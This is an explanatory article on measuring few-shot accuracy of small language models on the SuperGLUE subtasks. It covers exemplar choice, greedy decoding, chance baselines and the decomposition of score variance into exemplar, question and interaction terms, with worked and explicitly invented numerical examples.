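# Few-shot accuracy on SuperGLUE for small language models: exemplar choice, greedy decoding and the reporting of variance

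## The few-shot test and the SuperGLUE subtasks

Few-shot accuracy is the share of test questions that a language model answers correctly when its input also contains a few solved examples of the same task. Researchers use it to compare models without further training. SuperGLUE, a suite of eight English reading and reasoning subtasks from 2019, is a common source of questions for small models. The score depends on the model, but also on which solved examples the tester picked, their order, and how the tester turned the model's output into an answer. Several SuperGLUE subtasks are also tiny, and one has only 56 questions.

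A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and computes the probabilities again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numerical weights set during training. By convention, a small language model has up to about 10 billion parameters. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) uses the same limit and counts only models with about 70 billion or more as large.

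*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave the few-shot test its present form. The test relies on what the paper calls in-context learning, in which the input text specifies the task through an instruction, solved examples or both, and the model predicts what comes next without any change to its parameters. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes the parameters in a further training run, typically on thousands of labelled cases. Despite the word "learning", Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

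### The protocol

An exemplar is one solved example in the prompt. The shot count, $k$, is the number of exemplars, and the exemplar set is those $k$ exemplars in a given order. Each subtask has a training split, which supplies the exemplars, and a separate validation split, which usually supplies the questions.

1. The tester writes an instruction that states the task and the allowed answers.
2. The tester draws $k$ exemplars at random from the training split. A random seed usually fixes this draw, so that others can repeat it.
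3. A template turns each exemplar into text, with names for the fields, line breaks, and a word for each label.
4. The tester appends the question in the same template and leaves the answer blank.
5. The model processes the whole prompt, and the tester obtains an answer, either from text that the model generates or by checking which allowed answer has the highest probability.
6. The tester marks the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
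7. The tester averages the marks over all $n$ questions.
8. The tester goes back to step 2, makes a new draw, and finally averages over the $S$ draws.

If $x_{is}$ is the mark for question $i$ under draw $s$, the accuracy of one draw and the mean over draws are

$$A_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{is}, \qquad \bar{A} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} A_s .$$

Suppose a model gets 34, 39 and 31 of 56 questions right under three draws of exemplars. The accuracies are 60.7%, 69.6% and 55.4%, with a mean of 61.9%. A paper that skips step 8 would report only one of the three accuracies. A training split of 250 cases allows more than $10^{19}$ different draws of eight ordered exemplars.

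Here is a complete prompt for RTE, the subtask on whether one statement follows from another, with $k = 2$:

```
Decide whether the hypothesis follows from the text.
Answer True or False.

Text: The morning ferry left an hour late on Monday because
of fog in the harbour.
Hypothesis: Fog delayed a ferry.
Answer: True

Text: Maria Olsen, who runs a bakery in Bergen, has published
a book about bread.
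Hypothesis: Maria Olsen was born in Bergen.
Answer: False

Text: The council voted on Tuesday to close the swimming pool,
which opened in 1962.
Hypothesis: The swimming pool opened in the 1960s.
Answer:
```

The right continuation is "True". Only the missing answer marks the third case as the real question. The second exemplar also clarifies a point that the instruction leaves vague. Olsen may well come from Bergen, but the text does not establish it, so the label is False.

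Testers vary nearly every step. Brown and colleagues used 32 exemplars on SuperGLUE because more would not reliably fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. They drew a new set for every question, except on WSC and MultiRC, which each used one set throughout. They also replaced bare label codes such as 0 and 1 with meaningful words. The template in step 3 can change accuracy a great deal. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions without exemplars. Its accuracy was 50.1% with one common prompt style and 72.4% with another.

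### The eight subtasks

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues chose the *SuperGLUE* subtasks from existing datasets and about 30 public proposals. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but the systems of 2019 could not.

In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), the model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a given text, regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. In Wang and colleagues' example, the text reports that the actor Christopher Reeve's widow has died, and the hypothesis is that Reeve had an accident. He did, but the text does not mention it, so the answer is False. CB (CommitmentBank) is a similar task with three possible answers. Each short passage contains an embedded clause, such as "we are setting a trend" inside "do you think we are setting a trend?", and the model must decide whether the passage supports the clause, contradicts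 it or leaves it open.

BoolQ pairs a Wikipedia passage with a yes/no question typed into Google. MultiRC gives a paragraph, a question and a list of candidate answers, any number of which may be right. In ReCoRD, the model reads a news article and fills a gap in another sentence with a person, place or organisation named in the article.

The remaining subtasks have short inputs. In COPA, the model reads a premise and picks the more likely cause or effect from two alternatives. In WiC (Word-in-Context), it decides whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, for example "board" in "room and board" and in "he nailed boards across the windows". In WSC (Winograd Schema Challenge), it decides whether a marked pronoun in a sentence refers to a marked noun.

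The validation sizes below come from Hugging Face's *super_glue*, the copy of the data that most people download. Random guessing means picking each allowed answer with equal probability. The last column gives the score that Wang and colleagues measured on the test split for always giving the most common label. The mix of labels in that split differs slightly from the mix in the validation split.

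| Subtask | Allowed answers | Metric | Validation size | Random guessing | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes, no | accuracy | 3,270 | 50% | 62.3% |
| CB | entailment, contradiction, neutral | accuracy and F1 | 56 | 33.3% | 48.4% (F1 21.7) |
| COPA | alternative 1, alternative 2 | accuracy | 100 | 50% | 50.0% |
| MultiRC | true or false for each candidate | F1 over candidates; exact match per question | 4,848 candidates | 50% per candidate | F1 61.1; exact match 0.3% |
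| ReCoRD | a name from the article | word-overlap F1; exact match | 10,000 | depends on the number of names | F1 33.4; exact match 32.5% |
| RTE | entailment, not entailment | accuracy | 277 | 50% | 50.3% |
| WiC | true, false | accuracy | 638 | 50% | 50.0% |
| WSC | true, false | accuracy | 104 | 50% | 65.1% |

(ReCoRD has no fixed labels, so its baseline picks the name that overlaps most with the other names on offer.)

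Wang and colleagues list 57 validation examples for CB and 278 for RTE, one more than each distributed file contains. They list 953 questions for MultiRC, while the file has 4,848 rows. Each row is one candidate answer, and each question has about five, so averaging over rows measures something different from averaging over questions.

How coarse a score is depends on the size of the evaluation set. One question is worth 1.8 percentage points on CB, 1 point on COPA, 0.36 on RTE and 0.03 on BoolQ. A model cannot score exactly 70% on CB, because the closest possible scores on either side are 69.6% and 71.4%.

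The second metric for CB is F1, averaged over the three labels with equal weight because neutral cases are rare and barely affect accuracy. For one label, $F_1 = 2pr/(p+r)$, where precision $p$ is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall $r$ is the share of the cases with that label that the model labels correctly. A model that always gives the most common label has a precision of 0.484 and a recall of 1 on that label, so its F1 is 0.652 on that label and zero on the other two. The average is 0.217, shown as 21.7 in the table.

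### Where small models start

The baselines matter because small models have often scored close to them. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) reprints the few-shot accuracies of the one with 1.3 billion parameters. That model dates from 2020, so its scores don't show what a model of that size can do now. The right-hand columns convert each accuracy to a number of questions and repeat the score for always choosing the most common label.

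| Subtask | Few-shot accuracy | Questions right | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 64.1% | 2,096 of 3,270 | 62.3% |
| CB | 69.6% | 39 of 56 | 48.4% |
| COPA | 77.0% | 77 of 100 | 50.0% |
| RTE | 50.9% | 141 of 277 | 50.3% |
| WiC | 53.0% | 338 of 638 | 50.0% |
| WSC | 49.0% | 51 of 104 | 65.1% |

On RTE the model did no better than a constant answer. On WiC it got 19 more questions right than half, a result a fair coin would match or beat about one time in fourteen. Larger versions did not do much better. Brown and colleagues found only the 175-billion-parameter model convincingly above chance on RTE, and even that model scored 49.4% on the WiC test split after they had tried several phrasings. They suspected that the models are generally weak at tasks that compare two sentences or snippets. Size is not the whole explanation. Samuel ran the same protocol on a version of DeBERTa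 with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained to fill in blanks rather than to predict the next token. It scored 82.1% on BoolQ and 62.2% on RTE, but it also stayed at chance on WiC, with 50.8%.

A model that ignores the question need not score exactly 50%. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is the commonest label, and $q$ the share of questions on which the model gives that label. If the model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, its expected accuracy is

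$$q\pi + (1-q)(1-\pi).$$

On a balanced subtask such as WiC, a model with no skill has an expected accuracy of 50%, whatever the probability $q$ that it gives the most common label. On WSC, where that label's share is $\pi = 0.651$, expected accuracy runs from 34.9% if the model never gives it to 65.1% if it always does. On BoolQ the range is 37.7% to 62.3%. Exemplars can therefore change the score of a model with no skill on an unbalanced subtask by changing which label it tends to give.

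Scores from recent very small models show how wide that band is. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) reports SuperGLUE scores for models of 500 million and 1 billion parameters, trained with or without the paper's added language exercises. Six of them scored between 40.6% and 59.1% on BoolQ and between 38.5% and 51.9% on WSC. All of these scores lie inside the band, so a difference of eight or ten points between two such models may reflect a changed preference for one label and no change in understanding.

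CB looks like the exception in the GPT-3 row, at 21 points above always guessing the most common label. The exemplars clearly had an effect, since the same model got 11 of the 56 questions right with no exemplars, 27 with one and 39 with 32. But its F1 was only 48.3, about what a model would score if it handled two labels tolerably and almost never identified the third. Accuracy also did not rise with model size. With 32 exemplars, the versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 67.9%, 60.7% and 66.1%, all below the 1.3-billion version. The smallest of the four is unlikely to have understood the passages best, and the gaps are only one, five and two questions.

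On WSC, Brown and colleagues had the model name the noun that the pronoun refers to instead of answering true or false, so the 65.1% baseline does not strictly apply to their score. The model got 64 of 104 questions right with no exemplars, 65 with one and 51 with 32. WSC was one of the two subtasks on which they used the same set of exemplars for every question, so one unlucky draw could explain much of the drop.

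### How researchers use SuperGLUE now

SuperGLUE has little left to measure in large and fine-tuned systems. In 2020, Brown and colleagues listed a best fine-tuned average of 89.0, against the 89.8 that Wang and colleagues estimated for people. Biderman and colleagues point out that benchmarks like this were designed for fine-tuning on a known training set with a closed list of labels, and that people now run them on general-purpose language models. The benchmarks' creators never wrote a reference implementation for this use, so each laboratory makes its own choices.

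Those choices differ widely across studies of small models. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model*, tested RTE, BoolQ, MultiRC and COPA with eight exemplars. They mainly used Llama-7B, along with models of about 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-Neo families. They compared random exemplars with exemplars that a search method chose for each question, from a pool that mixed the training data of all their tasks. Hakim tested 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 300 BoolQ questions and no other SuperGLUE subtask, using greedy decoding and a bare question-and-answer prompt. One question in that sample changes accuracy by a third of a point, eleven times as much as in the full validation split.

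*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses SuperGLUE to test whether what a model learned in pretraining carries over to structured language tasks, and places it between plain next-word prediction and factual question answering. Researchers also still use the suite for fine-tuning. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) trains classifiers for seven of the subtasks on top of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

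There is no standard shot count either. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones* (2026) varied the number of exemplars on three entailment datasets that resemble RTE but are not part of SuperGLUE. Ten or 15 exemplars gave the best result in most cases, but Mistral did best with three on one dataset, ten on another and two on the last.

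## What a few-shot accuracy score estimates

A model that answers 39 of the 56 CB questions correctly has an accuracy of 69.6% on those questions, with the exemplars the tester happened to draw. People usually use that figure to estimate how well the model handles this kind of question when given a few exemplars. The size of the likely error depends on exactly what they want to estimate, and papers seldom state what that is.

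### The target

Hold the model, the shot count, the instruction, the template and the method of reading off answers fixed. The usual target is the average of the mark $x_{is}$ (1 or 0, for question $i$ with exemplar set $s$) over all questions of the same kind and over all exemplar sets that the tester could have drawn:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_s\,[x_{is}].$$

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, define the aim of few-shot learning in nearly the same way, as low expected loss (a measure of error) over random training and validation sets. They add that the loss should also vary little between training sets, because in many applications the worst case matters as well as the average.

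"All questions of the same kind" is an idealisation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of similar questions. Nobody collected the CB passages that way, but without some such assumption we can't use a score on 56 questions to estimate accuracy on any others.

The population of exemplar sets is more concrete, since it contains every set that the tester's drawing rule can produce. Changing the rule therefore changes what the score estimates. HELM, a large benchmark suite described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), uses five exemplars and makes sure that they cover the most frequent labels. *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) adopts the same rule because uniform random draws tend to miss rare labels. A label that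 makes up 5% of the training split is absent from about two thirds of uniform draws of eight exemplars. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, prescribes one hand-picked prompt per task, with five good exemplars and a balanced mix of labels. This makes scores from different laboratories easier to compare, but each score estimates accuracy with that one prompt, and other exemplars could give a different figure.

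### Splitting a mark into its parts

Any mark splits into four parts:

$$x_{is} = \mu + a_s + b_i + c_{is}.$$

The exemplar-set effect $a_s$ is the accuracy that set $s$ would give over all questions, minus $\mu$. The question effect $b_i$ is the share of exemplar sets with which the model gets question $i$ right, minus $\mu$. The interaction $c_{is}$ is what remains of the score on question $i$ with set $s$ after subtracting $\mu$, $a_s$ and $b_i$.

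Suppose $\mu$ is 0.70, the tester has drawn an exemplar set that gives 75% accuracy over all questions, and the model gets this question right with 90% of exemplar sets. The first three parts add up to 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.95. If the model answers correctly, the interaction is 0.05. If it answers wrongly, the interaction is −0.95, because with this set the model fails on a question that it usually gets right.

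Let $A$, $Q$ and $I$ be the variances of $a_s$, $b_i$ and $c_{is}$. ($A$ is the exemplar variance, while $A_s$ is the accuracy of one draw.) Because every mark is 0 or 1, the three variances add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. If exemplars made no difference to any answer, $A$ and $I$ would be zero and $Q$ would equal $\mu(1-\mu)$. The split holds even if the effects are not additive inside the model, because the interaction includes any departure from additivity.

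Now let the tester draw $R$ exemplar sets and use each of them on all $n$ questions. The mean accuracy over the $nR$ marks is

$$\hat\mu = \mu + \frac{1}{R}\sum_s a_s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i + \frac{1}{nR}\sum_i\sum_s c_{is}.$$

An average of $R$ independent terms has $1/R$ of the variance of one term, so the exemplar-set effects contribute $A/R$. In the same way, the question effects contribute $Q/n$. The interactions average to zero over all questions for any given set, and over all sets for any given question. They are therefore uncorrelated with the other effects and with one another, and they contribute $I/(nR)$. The contributions add up to the squared standard error:

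$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A}{R} + \frac{Q}{n} + \frac{I}{nR}.$$

If every question gets its own fresh draw instead, no two marks share an exemplar set or a question. The score is then an average of $n$ independent marks, and

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A + Q + I}{n} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}.$$

This is the usual formula for a proportion. Drawing new exemplars for each question divides the exemplar variance by the number of questions, whereas using the same exemplar sets for every question divides it only by the number of sets.

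*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same algebra to different wordings of a prompt and adds terms for the temperature setting, the judge model and repeated calls. The formulas here assume greedy decoding on a system that returns the same answer every time. Sampling answers at random adds another term, the variance of that sampling divided by the total number of calls. The formulas also assume that the questions are independent, which is false for MultiRC, where several candidate answers share a paragraph.

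### A worked case

These invented numbers show the sizes involved. A model has a true accuracy of 0.70, with $A = 0.0025$, $Q = 0.15$ and $I = 0.0575$, which add up to the required 0.21. The exemplar variance $A$ corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about one exemplar set in six gives a true accuracy below 65% if the effects are roughly normal. The table shows the standard error of the score in percentage points.

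| Design | Calls per question | CB (56 questions) | BoolQ (3,270 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exemplar set for all questions | 1 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Three sets, each on all questions | 3 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Ten sets, each on all questions | 10 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| A fresh set for every question | 1 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Ten fresh sets for every question | 10 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited sets | – | 5.2 | 0.7 |

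For CB with one exemplar set, the variance is 0.0025 + 0.15/56 + 0.0575/56 = 0.0062, which gives a standard error of 7.9 points. With ten sets, the exemplar variance and the interaction both shrink by a factor of ten, but the question term stays at 0.0027. That term alone gives a standard error of 5.2 points, so drawing more sets cannot bring the error below that. CB has 56 questions, and a standard error of 2 points would require at least 375.

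On BoolQ, the error from question sampling is only 0.7 points, and nearly all of the 5.1-point total comes from using a single exemplar set. Adding another 3,000 questions would leave the total at about 5 points, while drawing 47 exemplar sets would reduce it to 1 point. Adding questions and drawing more sets each reduce only one of the two sources of error.

Papers usually compute the error bar with the formula for a proportion, $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/n}$. Miller recommends reporting it beside every score, and for a question-and-answer test with a fixed prompt it correctly measures the uncertainty about new questions with that prompt. But it is too small as an error bar on $\mu$ when all questions share one exemplar set. In the invented case it gives 6.1 points on CB instead of the correct 7.9, and 0.8 on BoolQ instead of 5.1. If the errors are roughly normal, a "95%" interval built from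 it contains $\mu$ about 87% of the time on CB and 24% of the time on BoolQ. In Messing's simulations, too, the ordinary intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the variance they omit does not shrink with more questions.

The balance between the variances differs from one test to another, so the invented values may not hold for a given test. Messing tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and attributed about 80% of the variance of the mean to differences between questions. All the terms involving the wording of the prompt came to 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. He then compared ways of allocating a limited number of calls, and the best was to use all 200 available questions before adding further wordings. When many calls were allowed, this plan had about half the error of a plan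 that kept to one wording. Testers using SuperGLUE are in much the same position, since the questions run out early and only the exemplars remain to vary. But Messing varied wordings rather than exemplars, and exemplars may matter more. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that accuracy can still vary widely between exemplar sets when the prompt contains 16 exemplars.

### What a spread across seeds leaves out

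Many papers run the test with several random seeds and report the mean accuracy and its standard deviation across seeds. Each seed gives a new exemplar set, but the questions stay the same. A hard question is just as hard under every seed, so the question effects shift all the accuracies by the same amount and cancel out of the differences. What remains is the exemplar-set effect and the average interaction over $n$ questions. The squared seed spread therefore estimates

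$$A + \frac{I}{n},$$

and $Q$ does not appear in it.

In the CB case, the spread across seeds would be about 5.9 points, so the standard error of a mean over ten seeds is $5.9/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.9$ points. This gives a 95% interval of ±3.7 points. For a claim about new questions, the standard error is 5.5 points and the interval is ±10.8, so the interval from seeds alone would contain the true accuracy only about half the time. On BoolQ, the seeds alone give 1.6 points and the correct figure is 1.7, so using only the seeds makes almost no difference.

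The narrower interval correctly describes the uncertainty in the model's mean accuracy on these 56 questions, over all the exemplar sets that the tester could have drawn. It is the right interval for judging whether a colleague with other seeds would get a similar mean on the same file. Perez and colleagues, for example, tested prompts on RTE, CB and WiC with five random training sets, and plotted the mean and standard error over those five. They were comparing ways of choosing a prompt for a given task, and they tested every method on the same validation questions. But such an error bar on CB would understate the uncertainty about CommitmentBank passages in general. With the invented variances, it would be 2.7 points long instead of 5.8.

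Seed spread also differs from exemplar variance. If all exemplar sets were equally good overall, so that $A$ was zero, the invented model would still show a seed spread of 3.2 points on CB, because each set would help on some questions and hurt on others, and with 56 questions these gains and losses would not cancel exactly. A seed with a higher score on CB therefore does not necessarily have better exemplars.

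### Estimating the three variances

A tester who has used $R$ exemplar sets on the same $n$ questions has a table of marks with a row for each question and a column for each draw. Two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, separates $A$, $Q$ and $I$. Let $\bar x_{i\cdot}$ be the mean of row $i$, $\bar x_{\cdot s}$ the mean of column $s$ and $\bar x$ the mean of the whole table. The tester computes three mean squares:

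| Mean square | Formula | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Draws, $M_A$ | $\dfrac{n}{R-1}\sum_s(\bar x_{\cdot s}-\bar x)^2$ | $I + nA$ |
| Questions, $M_Q$ | $\dfrac{R}{n-1}\sum_i(\bar x_{i\cdot}-\bar x)^2$ | $I + RQ$ |
| Interaction, $M_I$ | $\dfrac{1}{(n-1)(R-1)}\sum_i\sum_s(x_{is}-\bar x_{i\cdot}-\bar x_{\cdot s}+\bar x)^2$ | $I$ |

Solving for the variances gives $\hat I = M_I$, $\hat A = (M_A - M_I)/n$ and $\hat Q = (M_Q - M_I)/R$. If $\hat A$ comes out negative, the usual practice is to set it to zero. Substituting these into the formula for the standard error gives a simple result:

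$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2 = \frac{M_A + M_Q - M_I}{nR}.$$

The model in the earlier example got 34, 39 and 31 of 56 questions right under three draws. These totals are not enough to estimate the variance components, because they do not show whether the same questions went wrong each time. Suppose that the model got 24 questions right under all three draws, 12 under two, 8 under one and 12 under none. The mean squares are then 0.292 for draws, 0.478 for questions and 0.116 for the interaction. This gives $\hat A = 0.0031$ (a standard deviation of 5.6 points), $\hat Q = 0.121$ and $\hat I = 0.116$. The mean accuracy is 61.9%, with a standard error of 6.2 points. Calculated from the three totals alone, the standard error would be 4.2 points.

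Such estimates of $A$ are rough when there are few draws. If the accuracies are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the true seed spread runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the measured spread with three draws, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Three draws can be enough to detect an effect of exemplar choice, but they are too few to estimate its size well.

Messing fits the same kind of model with restricted maximum likelihood, which also works with incomplete tables, and recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from. A table with one mark per cell cannot separate the highest-order interaction from random error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which analyses ratings of classroom transcripts by 16 models under three prompting strategies, therefore reports the two as one combined term, since each combination occurs only once. The combined term is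 pure interaction if greedy decoding is strictly repeatable, because there is then no random error. Testers who sample answers must run some cells more than once to separate the two.

Some analyses merge $A$ with $I$. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to benchmark questions that preserve the meaning, such as typos and extra spaces, and records whether each answer stays correct. It splits the variance of the marks into between-question and within-question parts, and calls the within-question share "brittleness". Applied to exemplars, the within-question part is $A + I$, and the invented model would have a brittleness of 29%. Brittleness cannot give the standard error of a score, because the interaction largely averages out over thousands of questions and the exemplar variance does not. With $A = 0.01$ and $I = 0.05$, the brittleness would be the same,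 but the seed spread on BoolQ would be 10 points instead of 5.

### One exemplar set for all questions, or a fresh one each time

Brown and colleagues drew new exemplars for each SuperGLUE question, except on WSC and MultiRC. HELM puts the same five exemplars before every question. Liang and colleagues, citing Perez and colleagues, chose this design because it better reflects real few-shot use, in which someone with five labelled cases puts those five in every prompt. Giving each of the 56 CB questions its own 32 exemplars fills 1,792 slots, and a person with that many labelled cases would have little reason to use a few-shot prompt.

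The case for drawing fresh exemplars for each question is mainly statistical. With one call per question, fresh draws cut the standard error on BoolQ in the invented case from 5.1 points to 0.8. They also make the standard error formula for a proportion a valid error bar on $\mu$ without any repetition. For example, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 39 out of 56 on CB, which has a standard error of 6.1 points. Brown and colleagues gave an estimated standard deviation of 1.2% for their scores on a test of 1,500 entailment questions, which matches the formula for a model that guesses among three labels. For WSC, where one set of exemplars served all questions, the formula gives 4.9 points for the same model's score of 51 out of 104. Including an exemplar effect of 5 points, as in the invented case, raises that to 7.0.

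Liang and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed set of exemplars makes their scores more sensitive to which exemplars are chosen, so they repeated every test with three different sets. With up to 1,000 questions and three sets, the invented model's score would have a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 for a single pass that draws new exemplars for each question. Over four fifths of the squared standard error would come from using only three exemplar sets.

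Averaged over all possible draws, both designs give $\mu$, which is also the average accuracy of users who each have one exemplar set. HELM's more realistic design can also show how much those users differ, but only if the tester repeats it with several sets. With one set, the tester gets an imprecise mean and no information about the spread. In the invented case, the typical user would see an accuracy about 5 points away from 70%, and a tester with fresh draws would not find that out. Fixing the random seed, as *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* does, makes the score reproducible but no closer to $\mu$. The paper itself points out that an unlucky set would affect the results of all the models.

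Fresh draws can also make the choice of exemplars look less important than it is. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, wanted to train their own system on GPT-3's exemplars, but GPT-3 had used a different set for each question on most tasks, and the sets for the remaining tasks were not available. They instead drew a single set of 32 examples per task with a fixed seed, and reported from correspondence with the GPT-3 team that the exact choice had little impact on GPT-3's performance. It is not clear what the team based this on. If they repeated the test with fresh draws, that would show little about the effect of exemplar choice, because such repetitions differ only by $\sqrt{(A+I)/n}$. In the invented case that is 0.4 points on BoolQ, although the choice of a single exemplar set moves accuracy by 5 points.

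The two designs give different results for F1, which is not an average of marks on individual questions. Suppose a model ignores the question on a balanced subtask with two labels, always answering "true" with half of the exemplar sets and "false" with the other half. Its accuracy is 50% under either design. With one fixed set, the model uses only one label, so the F1 averaged over the two labels is 0.33. With fresh draws, the answers are a random mixture of both labels, and F1 is 0.50. To describe what one user would get, a tester who reports F1 on CB should therefore compute it separately for each exemplar set and then average.

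Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, examined the trade-off by using HELM's results to compare two designs. HELM's own design runs every question with all three exemplar sets, while the alternative uses the same number of calls on randomly chosen pairs of a question and a set. The random pairs ranked the models more reliably. The researchers expected the true advantage to be larger, because they had only three sets to draw from. The random design cannot isolate the effect of any one question on a model's score, which they accepted because a benchmark does not need to show which question makes a model fail. In the invented case, 3,270 calls on BoolQ give a standard error of 2.7 points if the tester uses ten sets on 327 questions, and 0.8 if every call uses a different question and a different set. The tester cannot make this change on CB,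 because either design would use all 56 questions.

In an intermediate design, used in one experiment on retrieving facts, Perez and colleagues kept the same five exemplars but put them in a different order for each of 120 test questions, using every possible order once. This averages out the effect of order but not the effect of which exemplars the user has. Another intermediate design divides the questions among many exemplar sets. With 50 sets on BoolQ, each used for about 65 questions, the invented model's standard error is 1.1 points for the same 3,270 calls. The tester can also estimate $A$ from how much more the 50 group accuracies differ than they would by chance with 65 questions each. On CB each group would contain a single question, so estimating the exemplar variance there requires running many sets on all 56 questions.

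## How far accuracy moves when the exemplars change

The invented model above has an exemplar standard deviation of 5 points, but real models vary widely. On entailment tasks alone, researchers have measured spreads across seeds from 0.2 to 19 points, and model size explains only part of the difference.

### Five draws on CB and RTE

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) measured the spread on two SuperGLUE subtasks, CB and RTE. It used five random exemplar sets for each shot count, each in an arbitrary order and with the mix of labels left to chance. It kept one template throughout and used label-likelihood scoring, taking the label word with the highest probability as the answer. GPT-3's zero-shot scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 56 on CB and 277 on RTE, so the tests probably covered both full validation splits. The table gives the mean accuracy and the seed spread in percentage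 points.

| Subtask | Model | No exemplars | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | GPT-2, 1.5B | 44.6 | 49.6 ± 10.0 | 40.0 ± 8.3 | 48.9 ± 5.7 |
| CB | GPT-3, 2.7B | 44.6 | 33.8 ± 16.6 | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 43.9 ± 8.4 |
| CB | GPT-3, 175B | 30.4 | 50.9 ± 6.7 | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 59.6 ± 11.3 |
| RTE | GPT-2, 1.5B | 51.0 | 57.6 ± 2.1 | 53.2 ± 6.0 | 54.9 ± 3.0 |
| RTE | GPT-3, 2.7B | 44.8 | 49.6 ± 2.9 | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 49.2 ± 1.9 |
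| RTE | GPT-3, 175B | 57.8 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 66.2 ± 5.8 |

A standard deviation of 16.6 points means that two testers who each gave the 2.7-billion-parameter model one exemplar would get CB scores about 19 points apart on average. Some of that variation comes from interaction variance, which can't exceed 0.25 per question and so contributes at most $\sqrt{0.25/56}$, or 6.7 points, over CB's 56 validation questions. Subtracting the square of that maximum from the total variance leaves an exemplar standard deviation of at least 15 points with one exemplar, 10 with four and 5 with eight.

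With five draws and roughly normal accuracies, the 95% interval for the true spread runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The measured spread at eight exemplars is 8.4 points, so the true one could be anywhere from 5 to 24. The decline from 16.6 to 8.4 is a factor of two, but two spreads from five draws each must differ by a factor of about three before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On CB, the spread for GPT-2 declines similarly, from 10.0 to 5.7, but the spread for the largest GPT-3 rises from 6.7 to 19.4 and then falls to 11.3.

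A model can have a large seed spread on CB without any skill at the task. All three few-shot means of the 2.7-billion model are below the 48.4% scored on the test split by always giving the same answer. Suppose that half the passages in a validation set are contradictions, 40% are entailments and 10% are neutral, and that a model always repeats the label of its single exemplar. It scores 50%, 40% or 10%, depending on which exemplar is drawn. If the draws follow the same mix of labels, its mean accuracy is 42% and its seed spread is 11.7 points. On a subtask with two equally common labels, the same model would always score 50% and have no spread.

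### Small spreads at chance level

On RTE with four exemplars, the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% with a spread of 1.4 points, the smallest in the table. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was not doing the task, and the small spread does not make the result a reliable measure of understanding. A program that answered "True" to every question would have a spread of zero, and its score would not measure understanding either.

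The spread of 1.4 points is smaller than random guessing would produce. A fresh coin flip for each question in each draw would give accuracy on 277 questions a standard deviation of 3.0 points. With five draws, the smaller spread may be chance, but it is consistent with a model that gives much the same answers whichever exemplars are in the prompt.

The 175-billion-parameter model averaged 58.7% on RTE with four exemplars, with a spread of 11.9 points. The spread is largest when a model can do the task but only with some exemplars, so a model can become less stable as it improves. For example, a model might score 70% with exemplar sets that get it to do the task and 50% with sets that leave it giving one answer to everything. If none of the sets work, the mean is 50% and the spread is zero. If half of them work, the mean is 60% and the spread is 10 points. If all of them work, the mean is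 70% and the spread is zero again.

*Calibrate Before Use* also rescored the small model's answers after correcting for its preference for one label. On RTE with four exemplars, the correction raised the mean from 44.0% to 54.5% and the spread from 1.4 to 4.7 points. On CB, it raised the mean from 43.5% to 54.2% but cut the spread from 11.9 to 4.7 points. The spread across seeds therefore means little unless the mean is compared with the score from always giving the same answer.

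### Fine-tuning runs and the remark about GPT-3

Schick and Schütze reported, citing correspondence, that the choice of examples had little effect on GPT-3. Their own SuperGLUE results, which appear to contradict this, come instead from fine-tuning ALBERT, a 223-million-parameter model that fills in blanks, on 32 labelled examples. They repeated the training with three different sets of 32.

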